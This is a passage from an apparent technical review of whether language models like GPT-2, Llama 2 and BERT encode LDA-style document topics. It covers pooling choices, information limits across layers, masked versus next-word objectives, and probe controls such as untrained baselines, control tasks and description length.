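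The last token's improvement fits the prediction. Yao and colleagues suggest that averaging makes context available earlier, but then the average should have outperformed the last token in the early layers, and it only matched it. Rhetorical questions also depend on tone and word order, which word frequencies capture badly, so averaging early vectors may have helped little. Averaging should help more with topics.

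By the middle and late layers, averaging all tokens and using only the last token often give similar results. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 ways of pooling on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The task was to detect 17 properties of a passage, such as an academic tone, and most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long. Averaging all tokens scored 0.770 and the last token scored 0.764. The first token scored 0.502, which is chance level, because it is the same start marker in every passage.

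These properties aren't topics. A method that gives common words less weight scored only 0.606, and Agarwal concludes that it is harmful for properties of style. But it might well help with topics, since words such as "the" carry little information about a document's subject.

Other comparisons also show no consistent winner:

- *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B to classify documents. Averaging was ahead on one dataset (0.864 to 0.853) and the last token on the other (0.866 to 0.851). Fine-tuning may have narrowed the gap, because it lets a model move information to wherever the classifier needs it.
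- *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance content in sentences. The last token was best for environmental content, while taking the largest value of each entry across tokens was best for the other two. Averaging dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry.
- The benefit of averaging that *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* reports for generated text doesn't extend to the tokens of a prompt. A document in a probing experiment is more like a prompt.

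In the later layers of autoregressive models, averaging hidden states can give earlier tokens too much weight. At the embedding layer, every token has equal weight in the average. After attention, the first token can influence every hidden state, while the last can influence only its own. If each of six positions attends equally to itself and everything before it, the first token has 41% of the weight in the resulting average and the last has 3%. Real layers also keep each token's own vector, which reduces the imbalance, but the average for an article that changes subject could still reflect its opening too heavily. Even so, the averages that Zhang and colleagues used worked best on real text.

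### The limit on information across layers

Later layers can't add information about a document's topics, because they compute everything from the input. To state this limit formally, write X for the tokens, H for all the hidden states after some layer, and I(θ; X) for the mutual information between the topic mixture and the tokens, which measures how much the tokens reduce uncertainty about the mixture. A general result called the data processing inequality then gives

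I(θ; H) ≤ I(θ; X).

The inequality allows for losses, though, and one might expect a deep network to discard a good deal.

In theory, models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2 lose no information about the input as it passes through their layers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, with probability one over the random initial weights, an autoregressive transformer gives different hidden states to different inputs. The proof relies on the smoothness of the network's operations. For any two texts, the weights that give them the same hidden state form a set of measure zero, and a finite number of gradient descent steps has zero probability of reaching that set. Every layer therefore keeps all the topic information in the input, and depth can change only how easily that information can be read. The proof doesn't cover BERT, which may lose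 some information.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 texts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same last-token vector in any layer of any model they tested, including GPT-2. They also reconstructed 100 texts of 20 tokens each without error from the hidden states of a single GPT-2 layer.

Different vectors can still be nearly identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for the closest pair of texts were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. Under the theorem, a difference of 0.001 counts fully as information, but a linear probe could make little use of it.

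The theorem also applies to the last token's vector alone. That vector identifies one word at the embedding layer and almost surely identifies the entire text at the final layer, so a single vector can gain information with depth even though the layer as a whole gains none. Later layers can add less to the average embedding, because it already reflects the word counts, which are all that LDA uses.

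Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, looked at which words are hardest to recover from GPT-2's last layer. Their method searches for the input that reproduces the hidden states, one token at a time. With its widest search, it recovered 97.5% of ten-token texts exactly. Most failures involved common function words. The method almost perfectly recovered words with more content, which are also the words that distinguish topics. The search needs the model's weights and takes about 28 seconds per token, so its success shows that the words are still present but doesn't show that a probe can read them.

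### How long word identity stays readable

GPT-2's design gives a reason to expect word frequencies to remain partly readable in later layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so the average after any number of layers, before the final normalisation, is

E(c/N) + p̄ + (the average of everything the layers have added).

The word-frequency term stays in the sum unless later layers cancel it or add so much that it becomes hard to separate. To measure how much of the term remains, one could train a probe on the average embeddings and apply it to later layers without retraining.

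No such test exists for topics, but Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes to predict a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), from the hidden state at that word. Across 25 models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, linear probes were about 80–100% accurate in the earliest layers and became less accurate with depth. The drop varied widely between models, with accuracy falling from 90% to 30% in DeBERTa-v3-Large but staying relatively high in the deeper layers of Pythia-6.9B.

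The accuracy of probes with a small nonlinear layer declined less, and GPT-2 and BERT were among the models that improved most with these probes. Much of the information about the word's identity was therefore still present, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't recover. Linear probes for features marked by grammatical endings, such as tense and number, by contrast, stayed between 90% and 100% accurate in every layer.

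Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a less regular decline in newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Their linear probes identified the exact input token well in the first layers and worst around the middle of the network, after which accuracy partly recovered before falling again near the end. In both studies, words were easiest to identify in the early layers, but the results differ on whether the decline continues steadily. The studies used different targets and probes, and only Li and Subramani included GPT-2 and BERT.

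Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether shared words still affect whole-sentence vectors. They compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that used mostly the same words but had a different meaning. In the pretrained models, the distractor was often the closer match, even in the upper layers, though less often there. This suggests that pooled vectors continue to reflect which words a text contains, which is useful for a topic probe but a fault in a system meant to compare meanings.

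Word identity can become harder to decode without a similar drop in topic scores. A lemma probe must distinguish thousands of words, so predicting "storm" for "hurricane" counts as an error. The same confusion barely affects a topic probe, because both words indicate weather. The lemma probe also uses only the representation at each word's own position, while an average over the document includes information that attention has copied to other positions. Topic scores could therefore stay level across GPT-2's layers while the information behind them shifts from the identity of individual words to something more general.

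## How do GPT-2 and Llama 2 differ from BERT?

With 20 topics, a linear probe is about five percentage points more accurate at identifying a newsgroup post's main topic from GPT-2 than from BERT, and Llama 2 scores close to GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues looked for such a gap because they consider filling in masked words a "less expressive" form of Bayesian inference than predicting the next word. But their derivation doesn't show that BERT should encode topics less well, and the models differ in several other ways that could produce the gap.

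### The masked-word objective

Let M be the set of masked positions in a passage and U the set of unmasked ones. BERT's training maximises

Σₙ∈M log p(xₙ|x_U),

which adds up the log-probabilities of the correct masked words given all the unmasked words. If the words are exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem applies to any selection of them, wherever they stand in the passage. For one masked word together with all the unmasked ones, it gives

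p(xₙ, x_U) = ∫ p(xₙ|θ) p(x_U|θ) p(θ) dθ.

Dividing by p(x_U) and applying Bayes' rule, as in the derivation for the next word, gives

p(xₙ|x_U) = ∫ p(xₙ|θ) p(θ|x_U) dθ.

An ideal masked-word predictor therefore also acts as if it inferred the topic mixture θ. BERT predicts every masked word in a passage from the same posterior, p(θ|x_U), where x_U is the set of unmasked words. A next-word model such as GPT-2 or Llama 2 needs a new posterior at each position, starting with p(θ|x₁) and then p(θ|x₁, x₂).

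This means that the masked objective doesn't account for how the masked words depend on each other. Take the earlier example of two equally likely mixtures, under which "storm" has probability 0.02 or 0.002. If a document is "storm storm" and both words are masked, BERT's best prediction for each is 0.011, and these multiply to 0.000121. The true joint probability is 0.000202, because one "storm" makes another more likely. A next-word model can get this right by giving 0.011 to the first "storm" and about 0.0184 to the second, and its predictions always multiply to a probability for the whole document. This difference is presumably what "less expressive" refers to.

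### Why the derivation doesn't settle the matter

A probe outputs one topic mixture, and Luo and colleagues proved that ideal prediction of a single word already determines the posterior mean of that mixture. This holds for both a masked word and the next word. The probe therefore doesn't need the joint probability of several words. A next-word model also doesn't have to store more than the mean in its last hidden state, because at the next position it can use attention to return to all the earlier words.

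BERT's posterior is also usually based on more evidence. In a 100-word document with 15 words masked, BERT predicts each masked word from the 85 unmasked words on either side of it. A next-word model predicts each word from only the words before it, 49.5 on average, and has nearly the whole document only at the end.

The masks also change during training. A word that BERT has to predict on one pass is visible on another, so BERT has to infer topics from many different subsets of a document. If it could predict perfectly from every subset, it could reproduce a next-word model's predictions by starting with no visible words and adding one at a time. With 15% masking, BERT rarely has to predict from so few words in training, but the probe uses it on whole documents, which are much closer to its training inputs.

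### What the artificial documents rule out

The experiment on artificial documents removes four of the differences between GPT-2 and BERT. Both small models trained on the same documents and used 128-dimensional vectors. Every word came from the same list of 1,000, so neither model had to split words into pieces, and each document was only 100 words long, so it fitted easily into the context. BERT still did much worse than the autoregressive transformer when the topics were more evenly mixed.

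The training objective could still explain the difference, but the experiment didn't isolate it. Zhang and colleagues matched the models by size, at 608,747 parameters for BERT and 655,336 for the autoregressive transformer, but BERT had two layers and the other model had four. The autoregressive model also learns from about 99 predictions on each pass through a 100-word document, while BERT learns from about 15, so BERT may simply have needed to train for longer.

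BERT's scores look more like the result of a failure to discover the topics during training than of a less expressive objective. At α = 0.5, BERT was slightly ahead. At α = 0.8, its accuracy was 32 points lower, while LDA's had fallen by only four. A less expressive objective should reduce accuracy at every setting, and it is hard to see why it would cause such a sudden drop. To check, one could compare BERT's loss on masked words with that of a predictor that knows the true topics' word distributions. If BERT's loss were much higher than the predictor's at α = 0.8, BERT would not yet have learned its training task.

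The five-by-five control, in which Zhang and colleagues probed every model on every dataset, suggests that the models differ even at α = 0.5. The autoregressive transformer did much better on the dataset it had trained on than on the others, whereas BERT's advantage on its own dataset was smaller. More of BERT's score may therefore have come from the probe rather than from what the model had learned. However, pooling may explain part of the difference. The best probe for BERT used the average of the hidden states, which preserves much of the information about word counts whatever the model has learned, while the best probe for the autoregressive model used only the last hidden state. Repeating the control with the same pooling for both would show how much of the difference is due to pooling.

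### Other explanations for the gap on real text

Vector width can't explain the gap between GPT-2 and BERT, because it is the same in both. GPT-2 medium and BERT-large also have the same width and depth, and the gap between them is even larger, at 7.4 points, on newsgroup posts with 20 topics.

Context length should matter most on Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues don't report how they handled articles longer than a model's limit. If they cut each article off at the limit, BERT processed half as much of a long article as GPT-2, although LDA estimated the target mixture from the whole article. If they split articles into blocks and averaged over all of them, both models processed every word. Training data should instead favor BERT, since it was trained on Wikipedia and OpenAI removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training text.

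With 20 topics, BERT makes 13% more errors than GPT-2 on the posts and 14% more on the Wikipedia articles. With 100 topics, it makes about 6% more on both. Because the relative gap is nearly the same on the two collections, either context length and training data both matter little, or their effects cancel out. In absolute terms, the 20-topic gap shrinks from 5.1 points on the posts to 1.8 on the articles. This is only weak evidence for the explanation from training data, since the articles are easier for every model and leave less room for a gap. There are too few test articles (60) to tell which explanation is right.

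BERT has a smaller vocabulary than GPT-2, but that is not enough to cause the gap, because Llama 2's vocabulary is barely larger than BERT's and it does as well as GPT-2 on the newsgroup posts. Tokenisation could still put BERT at a disadvantage. Thompson and Mimno (2020), in *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters*, give the example of "disillusioned", which BERT splits into four pieces and GPT-2 into two. An average over tokens then counts the word four times in BERT, using pieces such as "di" that carry little information about the topic by themselves. Rare words often indicate the topic, so this could matter, especially in newsgroup posts full of misspellings and technical terms.

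The remaining difference is that BERT trained on text with masks, while the probe uses its hidden states for ordinary text. BERT's masked-word loss is computed only at the 15% of positions selected for prediction, so it doesn't depend on the last layer's hidden states at the other 85%. Of the selected positions, 80% contain the mask marker, 10% a random token and 10% the original one. Training still improves the hidden states at unselected positions indirectly, because the input doesn't show which ordinary tokens were selected, and BERT therefore has to prepare a prediction for all of them. But only about 3% of BERT's positions have both an ordinary token and a training signal, whereas every position in GPT-2 has both.

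In *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) measured an effect of this mismatch in RoBERTa, a later model with BERT's design. They ran RoBERTa on 5 million tokens of text, with and without masks, and counted the directions needed to capture 90% of the variance in the hidden states. The number was generally lower without masks, and the difference grew in the deeper layers. RoBERTa seems to use some directions only for masked positions, which leaves fewer for ordinary words.

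A lack of direct training on ordinary tokens is a more plausible cause of BERT's lower topic scores than a shortage of directions. BERT probably has enough directions, because a mixture of 20 topics has only 19 independent proportions, so the probe would need only 19 directions out of 768. But the theory describes what BERT needs at masked positions, and an ordinary document has none. A researcher could test this explanation by masking a few words in each document and probing the hidden states there. If BERT then matched GPT-2, the gap would come from how the probe uses BERT rather than from what BERT has learned about topics.

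RoBERTa would also make a better comparison with GPT-2 than BERT does. Its base version has the same width and depth as the smallest GPT-2 and splits text into tokens the same way, but it was trained to predict masked tokens. Tokenisation therefore couldn't explain a difference between the two models' probing results.

### Causal attention and the choice of token

GPT-2 and Llama 2 use causal attention, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In GPT-2, two articles that begin with "The" therefore have the same first hidden state at every layer, even if one is about a hurricane and the other about an album. Llama 2's input normally begins with a start marker, so the first hidden state at each layer is the same for every document.

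A model can predict the next token better if its hidden state at the last position summarises the whole text. In a 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a hidden state is a summary or a copy. They trained small transformers on random numbers and, in one of them, probed the hidden state at the tenth number of each sequence. The probe recovered the tenth number perfectly but the first nine only roughly, although the vector had 128 entries and could easily have stored all ten. It recovered the summary statistics of the ten numbers well, so the hidden state was closer to a running summary than a copy, at least for data in which order doesn't matter.

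BERT has no equivalent of this last position. After the first transformer layer, every hidden state can depend on the whole passage, and training doesn't require any particular word's position to summarise it. Averaging the hidden states combines whatever topic information the individual positions contain, which may be why it worked best for BERT even on the artificial documents.

In autoregressive models, the first token's vector can dominate an average over all tokens. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, compared six such models, including Pythia and Llama 3, and found that this vector becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times as long in the early or middle layers. If it is 1,000 times as long as the others in a 500-token document, it adds a vector to the average that is twice as long as a typical token's. This addition is mostly noise,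 since the first token reveals little or nothing about the topic. When the first token is a start marker, the added vector always points in the same direction and varies only with the document's length, so a trained probe can learn to ignore it. A clustering method can't learn to do this and might group documents by length. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids the problem.

### How the training task shapes the late layers

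Zhang and colleagues' only statement about depth is that earlier and later layers encode topics equally well. They don't say which models they tested for this or whether GPT-2 and BERT differed. There are reasons to expect a difference in the last layers, where hidden states become specialised for each model's training task.

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) gave the first detailed account of this specialisation. Voita, Sennrich and Titov trained six-layer transformers to predict either the next word or masked words, using the same English sentences, architecture and initial weights. They then measured how much information a hidden state contains about the token at its position. To do this, they took 5 million hidden states for the 1,000 most common tokens, grouped them into 10,000 clusters at each layer, and calculated the mutual information between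 cluster and token.

In the next-word model, information about the current token fell steadily with depth, while information about the next token rose. In the masked model, information about the current token also fell at first, as the hidden states took in more of the context. It then recovered in the top two layers, even on text without masks. This makes sense given how masked training works. When the model has to predict the token at a position that shows an ordinary token instead of a mask, the token shown is correct half the time, so reproducing it helps the model predict correctly.

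A second method led to the same conclusion. Voita and colleagues compared the tokens whose hidden states were closest to each other. In the next-word model, sharing the previous word mattered less in deeper layers, and sharing the next word mattered more. In the masked model, the neighbouring words mattered most at the second layer.

Voita and colleagues suggested that masked training might prepare a model better for other tasks, because the upper layers of a next-word model represent neither the current word nor the future very well. But Zhang and colleagues found better topic scores for the next-word models. The two results are compatible, because a probe can predict the topic without identifying the exact word at each position, or whether the hidden state reflects the word just read or the one expected next.

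Averaging over a document should reduce the difference further. If BERT's last layers restore each word's identity, their average reflects the document's word counts, much as it does at the embedding layer. Each hidden state in GPT-2's last layer reflects the words likely to come next. Over a whole article, those are roughly the words the article contains, so the average hidden state should also reflect the topic mixture. Both models could therefore have flat topic profiles.

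Clustering shows a larger difference between GPT-2 and BERT. Thompson and Mimno grouped the hidden states of individual words from 1,000 WikiText-103 articles and two other collections, and treated each group as a topic. They tested the last three layers of each model. The choice of layer made little difference for BERT. For GPT-2, the last layer gave poor topics that largely repeated each other, while the two layers before it did much better. With 500 topics, GPT-2's second-to-last layer scored higher than LDA on coherence measured in a separate collection of newspaper articles.

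Thompson and Mimno attribute the poor topics from GPT-2's last layer to its vectors nearly all pointing in the same direction, so clustering by angle can barely separate them. A linear probe can cancel this shared direction, which would explain how GPT-2's last layer can be worse than BERT's for clustering but better for probing. Thompson and Mimno also found that RoBERTa gave poor topics in all three layers, even though, like BERT, it was trained to predict masked words. The training objective alone therefore doesn't determine how well a model's vectors form topics.

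### Pythia, Mamba and BERT by depth

Skean and colleagues measured prompt entropy, which falls as a text's hidden states become less varied, across all the layers of each model. It dropped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, which works from left to right like GPT-2 and Llama 2, but not in BERT. They argue that Pythia has to filter out details as it goes, while BERT needs to discard less because it has access to every token at once. Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's.

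Mamba is a problem for this explanation because it is also autoregressive, so it should show the drop too if predicting the next word caused it. Skean and colleagues describe Mamba inconsistently. One caption groups its "pronounced changes" with Pythia's, and another describes it as more stable. Their comparison of image models supports the explanation better. AIM, the only autoregressive model, had both an entropy drop and its best accuracy in the middle layers, while the accuracy of four others, including two that fill in masked patches, rose through the last layer. But these models also differ in their training data and design.

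The drop in entropy may be weak evidence about topics in any case. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier study, traced it to the first token's enormous vector. When one vector is a thousand times as long as the rest, nearly all the variation lies along its direction, and entropy is close to zero even if the other tokens' vectors are as varied as before. When they removed the contribution that made the first token's vector so long in Llama 3 8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits in the middle layers instead of falling to 0.02. The contrast between Pythia and BERT could therefore come mostly from one uninformative token.

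The models were more alike on the benchmark tasks. Pythia, Mamba and BERT all scored best at an intermediate layer, even though only Pythia had the deep drop in entropy. BERT's peak must have another cause, which may be the late return to word identity that Voita and colleagues found.

A more recent experiment suggests that in autoregressive models, a trained linear probe gains little from using a middle layer instead of the last. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. The experiment averaged the hidden states without the start marker, as a topic probe might. Moving from the last layer to one at 60% depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points, averaging a gain of about 0.5. Most of these tasks aren't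 about topics, but the small gain is closer to Zhang and colleagues' flat profile than to the largest improvements that Skean and colleagues reported.

Normalisation affected accuracy more than depth did. Within each transformer layer, a normalisation step rescales every token's vector to a similar length before the layer's small network processes it. Probing the vectors right after this step, again at 60% depth, raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points over the last layer's output, possibly because tokens with long vectors no longer dominate the average. GPT-2 and Llama 2 normalise their final hidden states before the prediction head, but not the vectors passed between earlier layers. Comparing these vectors directly with the final hidden states could make the earlier layers look worse than they are.

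## Does the probe show what the model knows and uses?

Comparing layers and models by their probe scores assumes that the scores reflect what the models compute and use. But the probe could be computing the topics itself, from hidden states that contain little more than which words occurred. And even if a model does compute something like a topic mixture, the model might not use it to predict words.

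### What the untrained baseline controls for

An untrained GPT-2 gives each token its own random vector, and its random layers pass much of that vector on. The averaged hidden states therefore depend on the document's word counts, and a probe can learn from its training documents which words go with which topics. On Wikipedia articles with 20 topics, a probe scores 58% on the untrained model and 87% on the trained one, so GPT-2's training accounts for only 29 points.

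Those 29 points could come from better word vectors or from better ways of combining words. One way to separate the two is to keep the trained word vectors and randomise only the layers above them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) did this with ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time. A linear probe for parts of speech was 96.3% accurate with a random layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, and 97.2% and 96.6% accurate on ELMo's two trained layers, so training the layers added less than one percentage point. The same test for topics would put random layers on top of GPT-2's trained embeddings. If a topic probe still scored close to 87%, the trained layers would be adding little that the probe can detect.

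Zhang and colleagues ran the untrained baseline only for the smallest GPT-2. An untrained Llama 2 might well score higher, because random vectors with 4,096 entries overlap less than random vectors with 768, so their average preserves word counts more exactly. An untrained BERT could score differently because it splits words into different pieces than GPT-2 does. It is therefore unknown how much of Llama 2's or BERT's score comes from training. Part of the five-point gap between GPT-2 and BERT on newsgroup posts could exist before training.

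The untrained score is also hard to interpret without knowing how common each topic is. If all topics were equally common, guessing would score 5%, and the untrained GPT-2's 27% would mean that the probe had extracted a good deal from the random weights. But if one topic were the main topic of a quarter of the newsgroup posts, a probe could score 25% by always predicting it, so 27% would mean that the probe had extracted almost nothing.

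In *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models*, Zheng, Vafa and Blei (2023) show how large this effect can be. They probed an untrained LSTM for 100 topics on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For one set of topics, the probe identified the largest topic 19.7% of the time, about twenty times the rate for uniform guessing. But it explained none of the variance in the topic proportions (R² = −0.01), so it had presumably learned little more than which topics were common. Reporting the score for always guessing the most common topic would take almost no effort and would make the accuracies in *Deep de Finetti* easier to interpret.

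### Control tasks

Another way to find out how much the probe learns by itself is to train it on a task that the language model cannot have learned, which Hewitt and Liang call a control task. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so the probe had to memorise the label for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

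On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. This supports Zhang and colleagues' decision to use a linear probe, although the 71.2% score on random labels shows that a linear probe can also memorise a lot.

Selectivity can rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe for parts of speech was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes there rely on it more. The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

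A control task for topics needs a different design, because a topic mixture belongs to a whole document, and if each document were given a random mixture, no probe could beat chance on new documents. One could give every word random weights for 20 fake topics and calculate each document's fake mixture by averaging the weights of its words. The fake mixtures would depend on word counts, as LDA's do, but the words in a fake topic would have nothing in common. If scores for fake topics fell with depth while scores for real topics stayed level, the later layers would be encoding topics in a form less tied to individual words. Zhang and colleagues report only that accuracy is equal in early and late layers, which could be true whether or not this happens.

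*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels used to measure it are unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has the same random label everywhere, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label.

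*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. A probe based on prompts scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had indicated the opposite. A word's identity determines its random label, and the hidden states contain that identity, so a high score on random labels can come from the hidden states as well as from the probe. This is a serious problem when comparing different kinds of probe, but it matters less when comparing layers with the same probe, because then the aim is to find out how easy word identity is to read from each layer.

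More recent work designs controls for the specific shortcuts a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, separately for each task and layer. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 in area under the ROC curve for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

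A topic probe can take a shortcut by relying on word counts. No control can fully separate topics from word counts when LDA supplies the target, because LDA gives documents with the same word counts the same topic mixture. The matching control would shuffle the mixtures among such documents, which would change nothing.

In their 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues used another kind of control, a target related to the one in the theory but not needed for the next prediction. In the experiment with four hidden states, they also probed for the state assigned to each position by the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the single most likely sequence of states. The probe identified the Viterbi state 80.8% of the time from the vector for the same position, compared with 86.5% for the state that was most probable given the symbols so far. The difference fits the theory, but some of it was unavoidable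 because the Viterbi algorithm uses the whole sequence, including later symbols that the transformer had not yet processed.

### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. One version of their method could be applied to topics.

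1. Alice knows the main topic of every document, and Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the topics in as few bits as possible.
2. She sends the topics of the first *t*₁ documents without a probe. With K = 20, this costs log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, per document.
3. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those documents. Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block of topics. If the probe gives the correct topic a probability of 1/2, sending it costs 1 bit, and if it gives 1/8, sending it costs 3 bits.
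4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the topics.

The total codelength is

*t*₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(block *i* + 1),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the correct topics in the next one. A layer gets a short code if a probe on it learns quickly and ends up accurate.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on parts of speech, using a probe with two hidden layers. The table gives their results for real and random labels. The codelengths are from a second version of the method, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights directly. The two versions gave similar results.

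| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random | Codelength in kilobits, real / random |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 |
| First | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 |
| Second | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the code for the random labels was 64% longer. The two upper layers were so close in accuracy that their order depended on the random seed, but the second layer's code was 21% longer than the first's, and this gap was stable across seeds.

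Zhang and colleagues found that earlier and later layers do equally well, but codelength could also reveal differences between them. Suppose probes on two layers of GPT-2 both reach 61% on newsgroup posts after 11,314 training posts, but after 1,000 posts one is at 55% and the other at 40%. The layer whose probe was at 55% would have the shorter code because topics are easier to learn from it. Codelength would not make LDA a better target, though, since a layer that preserves word counts in a form the probe can easily use would also get a short code.

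Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights above them. For recognising the type of a named entity, such as a person or a place, accuracy at the first layer was 95.0% with trained weights and 93.5% with random ones, while codelength was about a quarter longer with random weights (34 kilobits compared with 27). In the random version, codelength was nearly the same at both upper layers for every task, whereas in the trained version it changed from one layer to the next. If untrained transformers behave similarly, we would expect a flat profile when a probe relies mostly on word identity that the layers pass along. Probing an untrained GPT-2 at every layer would show whether the trained model's flat profile differs from the untrained one.

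### LDA as a target

LDA estimates topics from word counts, so a probe trained to predict its topic mixtures scores well by recovering word-count information. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) criticises LDA and similar methods because counts miss context and nuances of meaning. For example, an article about the making of a war film might contain "battle", "forces" and "attack" often enough for LDA to make War its largest topic, while a language model might represent the article as mainly about cinema. If the probe then predicted cinema, its answer would count as an error even though the model's representation was better than LDA's.

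The accuracies in *Deep de Finetti* measure agreement with LDA, which is only a proxy for the true topics. A model that represented topics more subtly than LDA could score lower than one that only tracked word counts. This is another possible reason why Llama 2 does hardly better than GPT-2.

Using LDA topics as the target also makes similar probe performance across layers more likely, because the word counts that LDA uses can already be decoded from the embedding layer.

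Zhang and colleagues' real-text results don't include a linear probe trained directly on each document's word frequencies, so they don't show how much word counts explain. If such a probe also identified the main topic of 87% of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2's score would show only that its last layer preserves word-count information well. On the artificial documents, the word embedder was a similar baseline, and it beat both transformers. On real text, a word-frequency probe would have tens of thousands of weights per topic and might overfit, so its result is hard to predict.

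Some recent methods infer topics from the language model itself. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Bayesian Inference to Uncover the Latent Themes of Large Language Models*, trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few hidden variables and reconstructs it from them. Here the hidden variables are topics, and the network reconstructs the language model's next-token probabilities. The topics can change at every step, so they can follow a text that changes subject, whereas LDA gives the whole text a single mixture of topics. The method's topics were more coherent and more diverse than those of leading topic models.

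*Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) prompts a language model with a document and an instruction, then trains a topic model to match the resulting next-token probabilities. It interprets these probabilities in the same Bayesian way as Zhang and colleagues do.

Topics derived from a model's next-token probabilities could replace LDA's as targets for a probe, but they would have the opposite bias. The model computes those probabilities from its last layer, so the topics should be easiest to read there, and a rise in probe accuracy towards that layer would be partly due to the target. Probing every layer for both kinds of topic would help, because a difference between layers that appeared with both would be hard to attribute to either target.

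### The link between topic accuracy and prediction

The second doubt is whether the model uses the topic information that a probe can read. In GPT-2, topic information in the last layer almost certainly has some effect on the output, though the effect could be tiny. The prediction head computes 50,257 scores from the 768 numbers in the hidden state, so moving the hidden state in almost any direction changes some tokens' probabilities. The only exception would be a direction that raised every score equally, because the softmax would cancel the change. Information in an earlier layer may have no effect, because later layers may not use it.

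The main evidence on the size of the effect comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used a regression to relate topic accuracy to perplexity in newsgroup posts. Their mixed-effects model covers 701,243 tokens and allows for some documents being harder to predict than others. The coefficient for topic accuracy is −0.15 (standard error 0.01), so perplexity tends to be slightly lower where the probe gets the topic right.

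The coefficient is 15 standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The residual spread, the typical variation that the regression leaves unexplained, is 3.22, more than 20 times the coefficient. If topic accuracy is coded as 0 or 1, it accounts for at most about 0.05% of that remaining variance. With so many tokens, even an effect of 0.02 would be statistically significant.

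The regression presumably uses the logarithm of perplexity, since the perplexity of single tokens can range from 1 to many thousands. If it uses natural logarithms, the coefficient means that the probability the model assigns to the correct token is about 16% higher where the probe gets the topic right. A typical residual corresponds to a factor of 25 in that probability.

The effect could be large on some tokens even though the average is small, because some words depend on the topic much more than others. If the whole difference came from one token in ten, it would be 1.5 at those tokens, making the correct token about 4.5 times as probable. The probe's errors also make the comparison less precise. When two topics are nearly tied, the probe can predict the wrong one even though the model has a good estimate of the mixture. Repeating the regression with only the words that are typical of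 a topic according to LDA would show whether the effect is concentrated in those words.

The relationship is still only a correlation, and the controls for document and position don't rule out other explanations. For example, a newsgroup post may end with a signature containing a name and a telephone number. These are hard to predict, and the topic may also be harder to decode from the hidden states there. Controlling for the document doesn't remove this difference between parts of the same post, and controlling for position removes it only to the extent that it occurs at the same point in every post.

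### Adding a topic model to a language model

If a language model lacks useful topic information, supplying it should improve the model's predictions. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, several research groups combined LSTMs with topic models and reported improvements. Zheng and colleagues tested four of these combinations against plain LSTMs of matching size.

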